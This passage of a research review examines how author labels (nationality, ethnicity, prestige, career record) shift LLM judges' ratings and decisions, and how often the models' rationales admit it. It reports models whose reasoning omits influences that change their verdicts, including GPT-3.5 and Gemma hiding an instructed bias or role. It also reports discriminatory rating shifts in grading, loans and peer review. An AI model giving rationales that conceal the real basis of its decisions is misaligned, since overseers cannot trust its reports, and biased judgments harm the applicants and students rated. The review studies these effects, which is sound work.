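| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |

Gemma and Llama both shifted by 37 points on ELI5, but the date appeared in nearly half of Gemma's rationales and in none of Llama's. When Gemma judged stories, the date no longer appeared in its rationales, but most of the shift remained. Claude 3 Haiku, the sixth judge, shifted by 71 points on LitBench, and its rationales never mentioned the date. Factual answers can go out of date, so a date is a good reason to prefer one over another. This may be why it appeared in rationales on ELI5 but hardly ever in those for fiction.

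A judge can also mention a label that has almost no effect on its ratings. Qwen often mentioned ethnicity labels, though they barely changed its ratings. Gemma mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% of its ELI5 rationales, but the net shift was zero.

A label can change a judge's rationale without changing its verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small open models pairs of summaries with the same content, labelling one as written by a language model and the other as produced by an older extraction program. They compared rationales from the blind and reversed-label conditions, keeping only cases where the verdict was the same in both. The wording leaned towards the descriptions suggested by the labels in about 43% of Mistral-7B's rationales and 25% to 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's, but in no more than 10% for the other three models.

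Tapwal and colleagues' results on verdicts are harder to interpret. Their score is the fraction of the total shift in verdicts from the blind condition that went toward the side favoured by the label. With the plain prompt, it was 1.00 under true labels and about zero under reversed ones. Since the favoured side switches between these conditions, a judge that picked the first summary more often whenever any labels appeared would produce the same two numbers. They also report no confidence intervals, so the study is better evidence about wording than about verdicts.

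Gemma's 46% is an average over all the rationales, including those for pairs where the label made no difference. The mentions of the date might have come mostly from rationales for verdicts that changed, in which case the rationales disclosed the date's influence fairly often, or mostly from the others. Finding out requires counting mentions only where the verdict changed.

### Searching for influences that models leave out

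In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) counted mentions this way and also automated the search for influences to test. They studied seven models making yes-or-no decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. Each model wrote out its reasoning before deciding (chain of thought). The procedure has four main steps.

1. Propose concepts. The program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 model reads these thirty and suggests concepts that might sway a decision, such as gender or a formal tone. It sees the applications but none of the decisions, and for each concept it describes one edit that strengthens it and one that weakens it.
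2. Write paired variations. GPT-4.1-mini produces two versions of each application, one with the concept strengthened and one with it weakened. GPT-5.2 then checks whether anything else of importance changed. This check removed 235 of 556 concepts. Résumé length failed, for example, because the longer versions also contained more achievements.
3. Discard concepts that the model cites openly. GPT-5-mini reads the model's reasoning on the original applications. If more than 30% of the responses use a concept as a reason, the program drops it. Merely repeating a detail from the application doesn't count.
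4. Test the pairs whose decisions differ. The model under study decides on both versions. If its reasoning cites the concept in more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed, the program drops that concept too. McNemar's test then shows whether the changes run mostly in one direction.

The fourth step starts with about 200 applications and adds more in stages, up to 2,500. It stops testing a concept early if the evidence is strong or a significant result has become very unlikely. Because the program tests dozens of concepts at once, it divides the 5% significance level by the number of concepts, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at about 5%.

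To check the procedure, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to be biased, telling it to hide the bias in 40 tests and to be open about it in another 40. The program found 34 of the hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 of the open ones. Deciding whether reasoning "cites" a concept takes some judgement. On 100 examples, GPT-5-mini agreed with the consensus of two human readers 84% of the time, and when it erred, it more often saw a citation where the readers saw none.

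### What the search found

Across the seven models and three tasks, the program reported 52 influences that the models mostly left out of their reasoning. Several are versions of the same concept, such as gender signalled by a pronoun or a first name. The effects were small, from 1.5 to 6 percentage points, and a test with only 100 pairs would have missed nearly all of them. Every gender effect favoured women, and every race or ethnicity effect favoured minority applicants. The program also found preferences for fluent English, formal language and, in one model, knowledge of Spanish.

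In one example of such an omission, a 55-year-old janitor applied for a loan and reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the figure "exceptionally high for a janitor", raised possible fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same figure "a strong income level" and approved the loan. The same income supported opposite decisions, much as the same literary criteria supported opposite judgments in Haverals and Martin's rationales. Across 1,490 applications, the approval rate was 6 percentage points higher for minority applicants, and the model cited ethnicity in under 2% of the cases where its decision changed.

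None of the 52 findings concerns authorship. They are about the person under consideration or the language of the application. The models were also deciding about people, whereas a judge grades a text. The program could hardly have found a source label, because it draws its concepts from the applications, which contained no reference to a human or AI author. The lack of such a finding is therefore no evidence that source labels are harmless. Arcuschin and colleagues note that users can supply their own concepts, so the same procedure could test source labels on essays or papers.

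The 30% limit would also affect which results such a test reported. If Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of the ELI5 verdicts that changed, the program would drop the date label despite a shift of 37 points. It would still report the similar shift on LitBench, where Gemma never mentioned the date. The procedure is designed to find unstated influences, so it excludes even a large influence if the model often mentions it.

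### What reading rationales can detect

If a judge writes in its rationale that an essay is better because an expert wrote it, a reader can identify the improper reason without running an experiment. But the presence or absence of such a statement doesn't establish whether the label changed the verdict.

Another experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues shows that a model's explanations can omit an influence that still affects its answers. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo agree or disagree with political statements while playing a radical Republican. The role raised its rate of agreement by 32 points, and it cited the role in 48% of the cases that counted. When they also told it to hide the role, the citations fell to zero and the effect was 39 points.

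Comparing models by their rationales is risky for the same reason. In university admissions, Grok 4.1 Fast cited applicants' race in 67.5% of its responses to the original applications, and GPT-4.1 did so in 6%. A check based on rationales would flag Grok and pass GPT-4.1, yet GPT-4.1's admission rate rose by a significant 2.6 points when an application suggested a minority applicant. There is no measured effect for Grok to set against this, because Arcuschin and colleagues' program dropped the concept for Grok before testing it, although they write that the bias works identically in both models.

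Models trained to reason at length may acknowledge the influence of some labels more often than other models do. Chua and Evans, cited by Arcuschin and colleagues, gave models hints such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Reasoning models acknowledged the influence of such hints in 59% of cases and other models in 7%. Arcuschin and colleagues found no such difference in their own loan task when they compared two models built on the same base, one of them trained to reason. Each had three unstated influences. They suggest that a model can more easily name an explicit outside signal than a preference absorbed in training. A source label is an explicit outside signal, so a reasoning judge might mention it more often than GPT-4o did, but none of these studies checked a reasoning model's full chain of thought for mentions of a source label.

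## Do an author's nationality, name and title change the rating?

Unlike the labels "human" and "expert", a nationality can suggest to a judge which opinions the author is likely to hold. In a large experiment on political and health topics, four models agreed less with the same statements when the prompt attributed them to "a person from China". Agreement fell severely on a few subjects and not at all on others. Studies of student work have also found effects of race and family background, but the best of them measured the wording of comments, and those that measured marks used very few texts.

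### Nine sources for 4,800 statements

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (*Science Advances*, November 2025), Germani and Spitale used four models as both writers and judges: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner (the R1 model of January 2025), xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large.

Each of the four models first wrote fifty one-paragraph statements on "the right position to hold" for each of 24 topics, including vaccination mandates, Taiwan's sovereignty and the structure of healthcare systems. All four then rated each of the resulting 4,800 statements under ten prompts, giving 192,000 ratings. One prompt named no source. Four credited a person, either with no nationality given or from the US, France or China. The other five credited an unnamed language model or one of the four judges, together with its country, as in "Deepseek Reasoner, a LLM from China".

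The judges rated their agreement with each statement from 0 to 1 and added a very short explanation. A judge could disagree with the conclusion of a well-written paragraph, so the results don't show that a Chinese label would lower an essay's mark for writing. From here on, one point means 0.01 on the agreement scale.

When no source was given, the average rating was above 90 points for every pairing of writer and judge, and mostly 95 or more. Germani and Spitale take this as evidence against the idea that each model carries its maker's ideology. But the judges were rating answers that they or similar models had given when asked for the right position, which makes the agreement less surprising. The high ratings also left little room for a label to raise them, so the experiment could detect penalties much more easily than bonuses.

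Taiwan was an exception. Without source labels, DeepSeek gave its own statements on the subject an average of 92 points but gave Grok 2's only 56. The University of Zurich's news item about the study, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, therefore overstates the result by applying the 90% figure to all topics.

### How far agreement fell

All four models gave lower ratings overall when the prompt used "a person from China" instead of "a person". The table compares the Chinese label with no label wherever the preprint's text gives a figure.

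| Judge | Statements rated | Change under "a person from China" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | All 24 topics | −6.2 points |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza together | −24.4 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | War in Ukraine | −23.2 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | War in Gaza | +1.2 |
| Grok 2 | Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza together | −14.2 |
| Mistral | Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza together | −4.5 (not significant) |
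| Mistral | War in Gaza | +0.9 |
| o3-mini | Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza together | −2.6 |

The figure for Taiwan alone follows from the others. Each topic had the same number of statements, so the three changes must average −24.4, which gives

3 × (−24.4) − (−23.2) − 1.2 ≈ −51 points

This would be more than twice the fall for Ukraine, although Germani and Spitale describe the Ukraine pattern as only slightly weaker than the Taiwan one. The University of Zurich reports a reduction of up to 75% for DeepSeek on such topics, but doesn't give the statements or baseline behind that figure.

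Taiwan and Ukraine account for half of the total fall in DeepSeek's ratings across the 24 topics, and its ratings on the other 22 fell by an average of about 3 points. Within one subject area, DeepSeek marked down statements on media freedom when they carried the Chinese label, but not statements on health misinformation or the regulation of social media. Germani and Spitale found no anti-Chinese effect in statements on climate and energy.

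Mistral's average rating fell by 4.5 points, which was not statistically significant, while o3-mini's smaller fall was highly significant, possibly because the test compared ranks rather than averages. If a few of Mistral's ratings fell sharply and most stayed the same, the average would drop without much change in the ranks. The published examples include sharp falls of this kind.

The number of ratings also makes the evidence look broader than it is. Fifty answers by one model to the same question will often make the same argument in different words, so for predicting results on new topics, the sample is closer to 24 topics than to 4,800 texts.

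Telling the models that a machine wrote the statement changed their ratings far less than telling them that a Chinese person did. Compared with no label, "LLM" lowered average agreement by 0.9 points for Mistral, 0.5 for DeepSeek and 0.3 for Grok 2, and raised it by 0.6 for o3-mini. The label "a person" also lowered the first three models' ratings slightly and raised o3-mini's. In the University of Zurich's account, Spitale calls the result "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content", which is a strong description for falls of less than one point out of 100. The high starting ratings can't explain why the falls were so small, since they left plenty of room to drop.

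### Did the judge expect a different opinion?

The explanations accompanying the ratings suggest why the Chinese label had such uneven effects. Grok 2 had written a statement in favour of recognising Taiwan as a sovereign state. DeepSeek gave it 85 points when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was "a person from China". The explanation for the 0 was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China Principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. The rating of a statement defending an independent press fell from 95 to 20, and the explanation referred to China's state-controlled media. The rating of DeepSeek's own statement condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine fell from 95 to 15 because the statement departed from China's official neutrality.

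Germani and Spitale argue that this is a shortcut rather than xenophobia. They say the models associate people with their government's position, then rate the statement from that presumed point of view.

The pattern across topics supports them, because general hostility to Chinese authors should have lowered ratings on climate policy and Gaza as well, and those ratings didn't fall. Something similar happened to Americans. Grok 2 gave a statement in favour of universal, publicly funded healthcare 95 points when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to "a person from the USA". Its explanation was that the proposal didn't match the American healthcare system.

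However, "expecting another view" can mean two things. The judge might adopt the presumed opinion of the author's country and report how far the statement agrees with it. Or it might keep its own opinion but mark the statement down because the text and the author don't seem to belong together. DeepSeek's explanation about Taiwan is compatible with either, while Grok 2's about healthcare sounds more like the second. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh et al., 2025) also gives some support to the second. The researchers gave models conflicting national accounts of historical events and manipulated the labels showing whose account was whose. Swapping the labels sometimes strengthened a model's bias towards a country, and sometimes led the model to point out the inconsistency.

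Germani and Spitale consider a third possibility, that developers' later training rewards models for echoing official positions on sensitive subjects. One of their examples fits this better than the others. DeepSeek gave a statement for Taiwan's independence 50 points without a source and 0 when the prompt said DeepSeek had written it, because it contradicted the One-China policy. In the reasoning it generated before answering, assessing the argument competed with following the Chinese government's line. The label may have prompted DeepSeek to apply a rule about what it is allowed to endorse, which needn't involve any belief about Chinese people.

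The experiment can't show whether the penalty comes from distrust of Chinese authors or from a mismatch between the author's nationality and the view expressed. Most of the statements expressed views that the judges already supported, so on Taiwan or press freedom a Chinese label usually came with a view that Beijing rejects. Adding statements that defend Beijing's position would separate the two explanations. With a Chinese label, the ratings of those statements should fall if distrust causes the penalty, and stay the same or rise if the mismatch does. A label such as "a Chinese critic of the government" would be another good test, since it keeps the nationality and removes the mismatch.

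If the expected-view explanation is right, DeepSeek's ratings of how far it agreed with a claim about Taiwan partly measured whether the claim suited its supposed author. The label's effect then differs from text to text, and adding a constant to every rating of texts attributed to a given country can't correct it. An average effect near zero wouldn't show that a label is harmless either, because large drops on some texts may barely change the average when hundreds of other ratings stay the same. If the same thing happened in essay grading, the students most at risk of lower grades would be those who argue against their own government's position.

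In these examples, the explanations from DeepSeek and Grok 2 included nationality as the reason, whereas GPT-4o's output never mentioned the expert label that influenced it. The author may have seemed relevant because the question was about agreement rather than clarity. But the examples are a handful out of 192,000, and Germani and Spitale did not count how many explanations mentioned the source.

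### Marks for students of different backgrounds

There is less evidence on marks. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of research on language models in education, describes an earlier experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave identical writing samples different scores depending on the student's described race, social class and type of school. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), ChatGPT gave a third-grade essay a higher score when the prompt called the student "White" than when it called the student "Black". The second result is an illustration using one essay, and scores can change even when the prompt does not, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen.

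*Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, presented at a conference in Los Angeles in April 2026, has many more gradings but hardly more texts. Eight models each marked two sets of mathematics answers thirty times. The sums were the same, but one set mentioned Whole Foods, a Tesla and violin recitals, while the other mentioned Dollar General, a pickup truck and quinceañeras (Latin American celebrations of a girl's fifteenth birthday). Four of the six answers in each set were correct, so both deserved 67%.

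Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the set with the poorer background 10.2 points lower, and GPT-4 Turbo scored it 2.1 points lower. GPT-4o mini scored it 1 point higher, which could easily be chance. The other five models gave both sets full marks despite the two wrong answers, so their equal scores don't show that they would penalize errors equally for both backgrounds.

The clues to the student's background are inside the work itself, so this is not a strict label swap. In the published example, the two versions also give different final answers. The Whole Foods version ends in $23.03, which is correct, and the Dollar General version ends in $23.0. The missing digit may be only a slip in the summary, but if it was also in the models' input, it could account for some of the lost marks.

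### The same essay, different comments

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) ran a much larger test, but measured the wording of feedback instead of a score. They had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B) comment, as a teacher would, on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. The basic prompt had no information about the student. The other versions added one sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is White".

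To measure the change, they compared the feedback under two prompts and picked the twenty words most typical of the label they were studying. They then calculated the share of words in the feedback that came from that list, leaving out common words and words about the essay topic.

| Label | Share of typical words with no label | Change with the label | Change with the opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
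| English language learner | 4.9% | +3.8 points | not tested |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | +4.3 | +1.0 (motivated) |
| Black | 1.0% | +1.9 | +0.4 (White) |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | +2.0 | +0.3 (White) |
| Asian | 2.4% | +1.4 | +0.3 (White) |
| Female | 6.1% | +0.6 | −0.4 (male) |

Words typical of feedback to Black students, such as "powerful", "excellent" and "experience", nearly tripled under the "Black" label, while "evidence", "claim" and "unclear" became less common. Students labelled Hispanic received more comments on formal English, and those labelled White more on argument and evidence. GPT-4o advised a student labelled Asian to capitalise "I" in order "to show self-respect and attention to detail".

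Tan and colleagues selected the typical words from the same feedback in which they then counted them, so some increase was guaranteed. The sizes of the increases in the table are therefore more informative than the fact that all were significant. The prompt also asked for comments that would "best address the student's needs", which encouraged the models to use any information they had about the student. A teacher may want some adjustment for a language learner, but it is much harder to see why a student's race should decide whether a comment deals with evidence or with personal experience.

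A score alone can also miss the harm. The models gave the same essay more praise and less criticism when the student was labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian or female. The grade might look generous while the student learned less about how to improve the argument. Education Week (2026) noted that the study did not include the newest models, although schools commonly use tools built on the ones it tested.

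### Names without a description

When Tan and colleagues replaced explicit descriptions with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, the effects were generally smaller, less consistent and often hard to distinguish from noise. However, names associated with Black students still increased the use of words typical of the "Black" label. This is a fairer test, because the word list came from a different set of prompts.

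A much larger study did find a consistent effect of names, but the names were inside the text and didn't necessarily belong to its author. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models on 39 tasks that involved classifying or rating texts. Eighteen of the models rated texts containing names associated with Black people as more aggressive. In newer models, Popov found no large average penalty for an Asian name in a file name, though the effect differed between documents.

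A title such as "Dr" or "Professor" indicates an author's standing, as a university's name can when a model reviews a scientific paper. GPT-4o's preference for answers attributed to "a human expert in the field" suggests that a title could raise a rating, but a title is a subtler cue than a sentence stating that the author is an expert. If titles affect ratings as names do, the effect could be much smaller.

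A judge may still infer details about an author when the name is removed. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), GPT-4o guessed students' gender and first language from unlabelled essays. When it gave a definite answer, it was right about gender 86% to 96% of the time and about first language 75% to 87% of the time. On some sets of essays, its scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native. This doesn't prove the guess affected the score, because the essays also differed, and unusual English could both reveal a writer's background and make an essay harder to grade.

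## Do authors' names and institutions change a model's review of a scientific paper?

Scientific papers usually list their authors' names and institutions, so a model reviewing them can see source labels that no experimenter added. In tests, models from 2024 and early 2025 tended to rate the same paper higher when it listed a prestigious university, although most ratings did not change. Describing an author's career in the prompt often had a larger effect than naming a university.

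### One manuscript under two names

The best-known experiment of this kind tested human reviewers. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a real manuscript by two economists at Chapman University: Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in 2002 and had more than 54,000 citations, and his former doctoral student Sabiou Inoua, who had 42. Huber and colleagues submitted it to the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance*, and the invited reviewers saw only Smith's name, only Inoua's, or no name. According to the news story *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous*, 821 researchers agreed to review it.

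The share of reviewers who recommended rejection was 23% with Smith's name on the manuscript, 48% with no name, and 65% with Inoua's name. Compared with the blind condition, the rate was 25 points lower for Smith and 17 points higher for Inoua, which together make up the 42-point gap. Since nearly half of the reviewers who saw no name recommended rejection, the rate had plenty of room to rise or fall.

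Comparing a Nobel laureate with a beginner is an extreme case, and evidence from ordinary decisions is weaker. In *Association between author metadata and acceptance*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied 5,313 borderline submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They found weak evidence that information about the authors was associated with acceptance, but they could only match similar papers, not vary the author names on the same paper.

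### The same test with a model as editor and reviewer

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, gave GPT-4o-mini ten articles published in the journal *PNAS* in early 2025. They invented forty authors whose names suggested a gender and an ethnicity, and placed each at two elite American universities and two less prestigious ones nearby. GPT-4o-mini had recognised who wrote six of the articles, so the researchers altered the titles and abstracts until it no longer did.

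As editor, the model scored each manuscript from 1 to 100 and decided whether to reject it without review (a desk rejection). As reviewer, it also received recent abstracts from the field, and it scored the manuscript, wrote comments and recommended whether to reject it. Fifty runs for each combination of author, university and article gave 80,000 answers per prompt, plus 500 for the blind condition.

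Howell and colleagues published a first version in September 2025 and a revised one in August 2026. The main rejection figures are the same in both, but the conclusions are more cautious in the second.

| Comparison | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Editor's score, author shown against blind | +2.4% | +1.3% |
| Reviewer's rejections, author shown against blind | −1.7 points | −1.7 points |
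| Editor's score, low against high prestige | −1.6% | −1.0% |
| Reviewer's score, low against high prestige | −0.6% | −0.6% |
| Reviewer's rejections, low against high prestige | +0.5 points | +0.5 points (p = 0.045) |
| The same in biology | "significantly higher" | +1.6 points (p = 0.062) |
| Reviewer's rejections at elite universities, Black against White authors | higher | +1.2 points (p = 0.914 after correction) |

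The first abstract reported a "strong and consistent" prestige bias and a significantly higher risk of rejection. In the revised version, Howell and colleagues call the rejection effects mostly fragile and base their main claim on the quality scores.

Much of the change comes from a correction for the number of tests. The researchers tested 65 effects within separate fields. If none of those effects existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁵, or about 96%. They used Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. This raised the p-value for Black authors at elite universities from 0.027 to 0.914. The editor's effects also shrank between the versions, which the correction can't explain because it changes p-values, not estimates.

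The editor's lower scores for less prestigious universities remained after the correction in all three fields. The penalties were small, at 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in biology and 1.7% in the social sciences, or between 0.4 and 1.4 points on a manuscript that would otherwise score 80.

The claim that showing the author cuts rejections by "roughly 25%" is less secure. Howell and colleagues get this figure by dividing the 1.7-point drop by an average rejection rate of 6.7%, but almost every answer in that average comes from a manuscript with a named author. Relative to the blind rate of 8.2%, the drop is closer to a fifth. The blind condition had 41 rejections in 500 answers, and a rate of 6.7% would have given 33 or 34. If the answers were independent, that difference would be only about 1.3 standard errors. The published standard error is much smaller, but it relies on variation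 between author names, and the blind condition has no names. The true precision may lie between the two, since rejections probably cluster on a few manuscripts.

The editor's desk rejection rate was 10%, and no label changed it by more than 0.03 points. All the rejections were in biology. It looks as though the model rejected the same one of the ten manuscripts nearly every time, regardless of its supposed author.

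All ten articles had already passed review at a selective journal. Howell and colleagues expect status to matter more for borderline papers, where a small influence can change the decision. This may also partly explain why their effect is so much smaller than the human one. Cohen's h is about 0.88 for the gap between Smith and Inoua and about 0.02 for the gap between the two kinds of university. But the names, manuscripts and task all differed, so the comparison doesn't show that status influences models less than it influences people.

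### What the model associates with a university

To find out why prestige might matter, Howell and colleagues had a model write 8,000 CVs for the invented authors. The model gave authors at elite universities tenure far more often, as well as more publications and citations, but tenure in the United States is more common at less research-intensive institutions.

At best, this suggests an explanation, because GPT-4.1-nano wrote the CVs but GPT-4o-mini reviewed the papers. The CVs also contained large gender gaps: 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women had tenure, compared with 53.7% and 40.8% nationally. Yet gender on its own hardly affected the reviews. A strong association in the careers a model invents may therefore have little influence on how a model rates a paper.

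The effect of gender depended on the university's prestige. Relative to men, women fared worse at the less prestigious universities than at the elite ones, by 0.6% in the reviewer's score and 1.6 points in rejections. Both differences remained significant after the correction.

### Nine models and 252 conference papers

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) tested more papers and more models. It used 252 submissions to ICLR 2025, twelve from each of 21 subfields, half of them accepted and half rejected. Each prompt contained the full paper with one author and one affiliation, and asked for a brief, "extremely selective and critical" review and a whole-number rating from 1 to 10.

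Each paper appeared under eight highly ranked institutions, including MIT and Tsinghua, and eight lower-ranked ones, including the University of Lagos and Savannah State. Each institution was paired with a male and a female author name, which made 16 × 16 = 256 comparisons per paper. The table gives the results for the accepted papers. The last two columns show how often the higher-ranked institution got the better rating, excluding ties, first using whole-number ratings and then using a finer measure.

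| Model | Stronger institution rated higher / weaker rated higher / tie | Stronger institution's share of wins, whole numbers | Share of wins, finer measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2 / 7.4 / 67.4% | 77% | not available |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7 / 9.8 / 67.5% | 70% | 63% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 15.3 / 6.2 / 78.5% | 71% | not available |
| Mistral Small | 14.0 / 5.5 / 80.5% | 72% | 69% |
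| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 13.6 / 9.5 / 76.9% | 59% | 54% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 12.8 / 9.4 / 77.8% | 58% | 55% |
| Ministral 8B | 4.3 / 1.5 / 94.2% | 74% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 / 2.0 / 95.5% | 56% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 / 1.1 / 97.2% | 61% | 67% |

All nine models favoured the stronger institutions, though the affiliation left the rating unchanged in at least two-thirds of the comparisons. Six of the nine showed a wider gap on rejected papers than on accepted ones, but by no more than 3 points, which only modestly supports Howell and colleagues' expectation that the effect would be larger for weaker papers.

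The two studies also measure slightly different things. Howell and colleagues kept the same names and moved them between universities. Macharla Vasu and colleagues matched names to countries, so a change from MIT to the University of Gondar also changed an American name to an Ethiopian one. Four of their eight weaker institutions are in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam or Zimbabwe, and none of the stronger ones is. Part of their affiliation effect may therefore come from nationality or name. Comparing only institutions in the same country, such as MIT with Savannah State, would reduce this problem.

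### Does the finer measure reveal a hidden bias?

Before a model outputs a rating, it assigns a probability to each possible number. The finer measure, which Macharla Vasu and colleagues call a soft rating, averages the numbers using those probabilities:

soft rating = Σ r × P(r), for r from 1 to 10

Suppose a model gives a 55% probability to a rating of 6 and 45% to a 7. Its most likely answer is 6, but its soft rating, the probability-weighted average, is 6.45. If listing a weaker university shifts the probabilities to 58% and 42%, the most likely answer is still 6, while the soft rating falls to 6.42.

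For Ministral 8B, the stronger institutions won 4.3% of comparisons on whole-number ratings and 68.6% on soft ratings. Macharla Vasu and colleagues interpret the difference as a bias that later training has masked but not removed. A simpler explanation is that soft ratings rarely tie, because they go to two decimal places and even a lead of 0.01 counts as a win. The weaker institutions' wins also rose, from 1.5% to 26.6%.

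When ties are excluded, the bias looks no stronger on soft ratings than on whole numbers. The stronger institutions' share of Ministral's wins was 74% on whole numbers and 72% on soft ratings, and the share was also lower on soft ratings for five of the seven models with both measures. Soft ratings are useful for detecting effects too small to change the final number. Showing that training had hidden a bias would require comparing the same model before and after that training.

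### Seniority, publications and gender

Descriptions of an author's career moved the ratings more often than affiliations did. QwQ, GPT-4o Mini and Mistral Small rated an accepted paper higher in over 40% of comparisons when the prompt credited its author with 100 publications at top venues rather than none. All nine models favoured the longer record. Changing the author from an undergraduate to a senior principal investigator, who leads a research group, raised ratings in about 25% to 45% of comparisons for the more sensitive models and 6% to 15% for some of the smaller ones. The opposite result was rare in both tests.

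Every version included a publication count, so the comparison can't separate a reward for a long record from a penalty for having none. An explicit "0 publications" is also unusual on a submission and may attract more attention than a missing record would.

The effects of gender were smaller and differed between models. Gemini favoured men in two of the four tests and was almost even in the other two, while Mistral Small favoured women in all four. GPT-4o Mini, the model Howell and colleagues used, slightly favoured women at both MIT and Gondar, and a little more at Gondar. So Howell and colleagues' clearest gender finding, an extra penalty for women at less prestigious universities, did not reappear in the same model with different papers and names. The penalty may depend on the field, the prompt or the particular universities.

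### Could an affiliation change the decision?

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also turned four models' ratings into accept or reject decisions, using a cut-off based on ICLR's acceptance rate of 31.7%. They compared the decisions on each paper with and without a named author.

| Model | Accepted papers that fell below the cut-off: stronger / weaker institution | Rejected papers that rose above it: stronger / weaker institution |
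|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 19.0% / 23.0% | 7.1% / 4.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 17.5% / 23.8% | 6.3% / 3.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 3.2% / 7.9% | 21.4% / 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 10.3% / 17.5% | 16.7% / 10.3% |

With QwQ, 21.4% of the rejected papers rose above the acceptance cut-off when the author came from a stronger institution, and 17.5% did when the author came from a weaker one. Most of the change therefore came from adding any author at all. Across the table, the difference between stronger and weaker institutions was 2 to 7 points, or three to nine papers out of 126. The exact rates are doubtful because Macharla Vasu and colleagues describe the cut-off as the 31.7th percentile of the ratings, which, taken literally, would accept about two-thirds of papers instead of one-third.

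### What the reviews said about affiliations

Some models wrote openly about the author's institution, whereas GPT-4o did not openly mention the expert label. Gemini described the University of Lagos as a sign of "potential resource constraints", but never mentioned a stronger institution. Another review described the authors' Carnegie Mellon affiliation as "a good sign".

In one example from *Justice in Judgment*, a model reviewing a paper attributed to Dong A University in Vietnam described the university as one "which I don't recognize as a top institution, but that shouldn't bias the review". QwQ sometimes rated the weaker institution higher after mentioning it. Macharla Vasu and colleagues attribute this to overcompensation, possibly from training for fairness. They collected these passages as illustrations and did not count them, so the passages don't show how often reviews acknowledge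 the institution.

### CVs and famous names

In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) tested in more detail how information about an author's career affects scores. Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8×7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored abstracts from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, including grammar and originality. In two experiments, the models scored 500 abstracts first with only the author's name and then with an invented CV, either impressive or weak. In a third, they scored 1,000 abstracts first without an author and then under the name of a famous researcher in the field.

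The weak CVs had the most consistent effect, lowering scores in three of the four models. Famous names raised scores less consistently, and impressive CVs had the least effect, with no significant change for Claude or Mixtral. These results fit a penalty for low standing better than a reward for high standing, and they suggest that a good part of the publication effect Macharla Vasu and colleagues found came from the author with no publications.

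However, many abstracts already had top marks, which left no room for a bonus. Sajeva and Merialdo therefore looked for increases among the lowest-scoring tenth of abstracts and for decreases among the highest-scoring tenth. But unusually low scores tend to rise, and unusually high ones tend to fall, after almost any change to the prompt, so some of the movement might have appeared if they had added a page of irrelevant text instead. They ran every prompt twice at temperature zero and got identical scores, but that doesn't measure how much irrelevant text would change the scores.

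Sajeva and Merialdo also suggest that larger models are more easily influenced, perhaps because they store more information about authors and institutions. This pattern is tentative because it comes from four models from three developers, and the ICLR results don't support it. In the ICLR results, the affiliation changed the whole-number ratings of Llama 3.1 70B even less often than those of Llama 3.1 8B.

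### A study that found no affiliation bias

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported no affiliation bias in the five open models they tested. The models read 200 published papers on organ transplantation and predicted whether each had appeared in the top, second, third or bottom quarter of the field's journals. Each paper was presented in three versions, with no affiliation, a prestigious affiliation or a less prestigious one. No model's results differed significantly between versions, although the differences for Qwen 2.5 (p = 0.054) and Gemma 2 (p = 0.08) were close to significant.

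The counts behind that conclusion still differ in the usual direction, with all five models placing more papers in the top half of journals under the prestigious affiliation than under the less prestigious one. On average, the models placed 53.6% of papers in the top half with the prestigious affiliation, 51.5% with the less prestigious one and 49.7% with none. The gap of about two points could be chance, but its size is what the other studies would lead one to expect.

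The test was also weak. Shen and colleagues compared the three sets of guesses as if they came from different papers, which discards the main advantage of a label swap. The models were also poor at the task, getting at most 35% of their guesses exactly right, when random guessing would get 25%. The result is better evidence that any effect was small than that there was none. In an earlier test that Shen and colleagues describe, GPT-3.5 also showed a small effect, accepting abstracts from higher-ranked institutions 1.7 percentage points more often.

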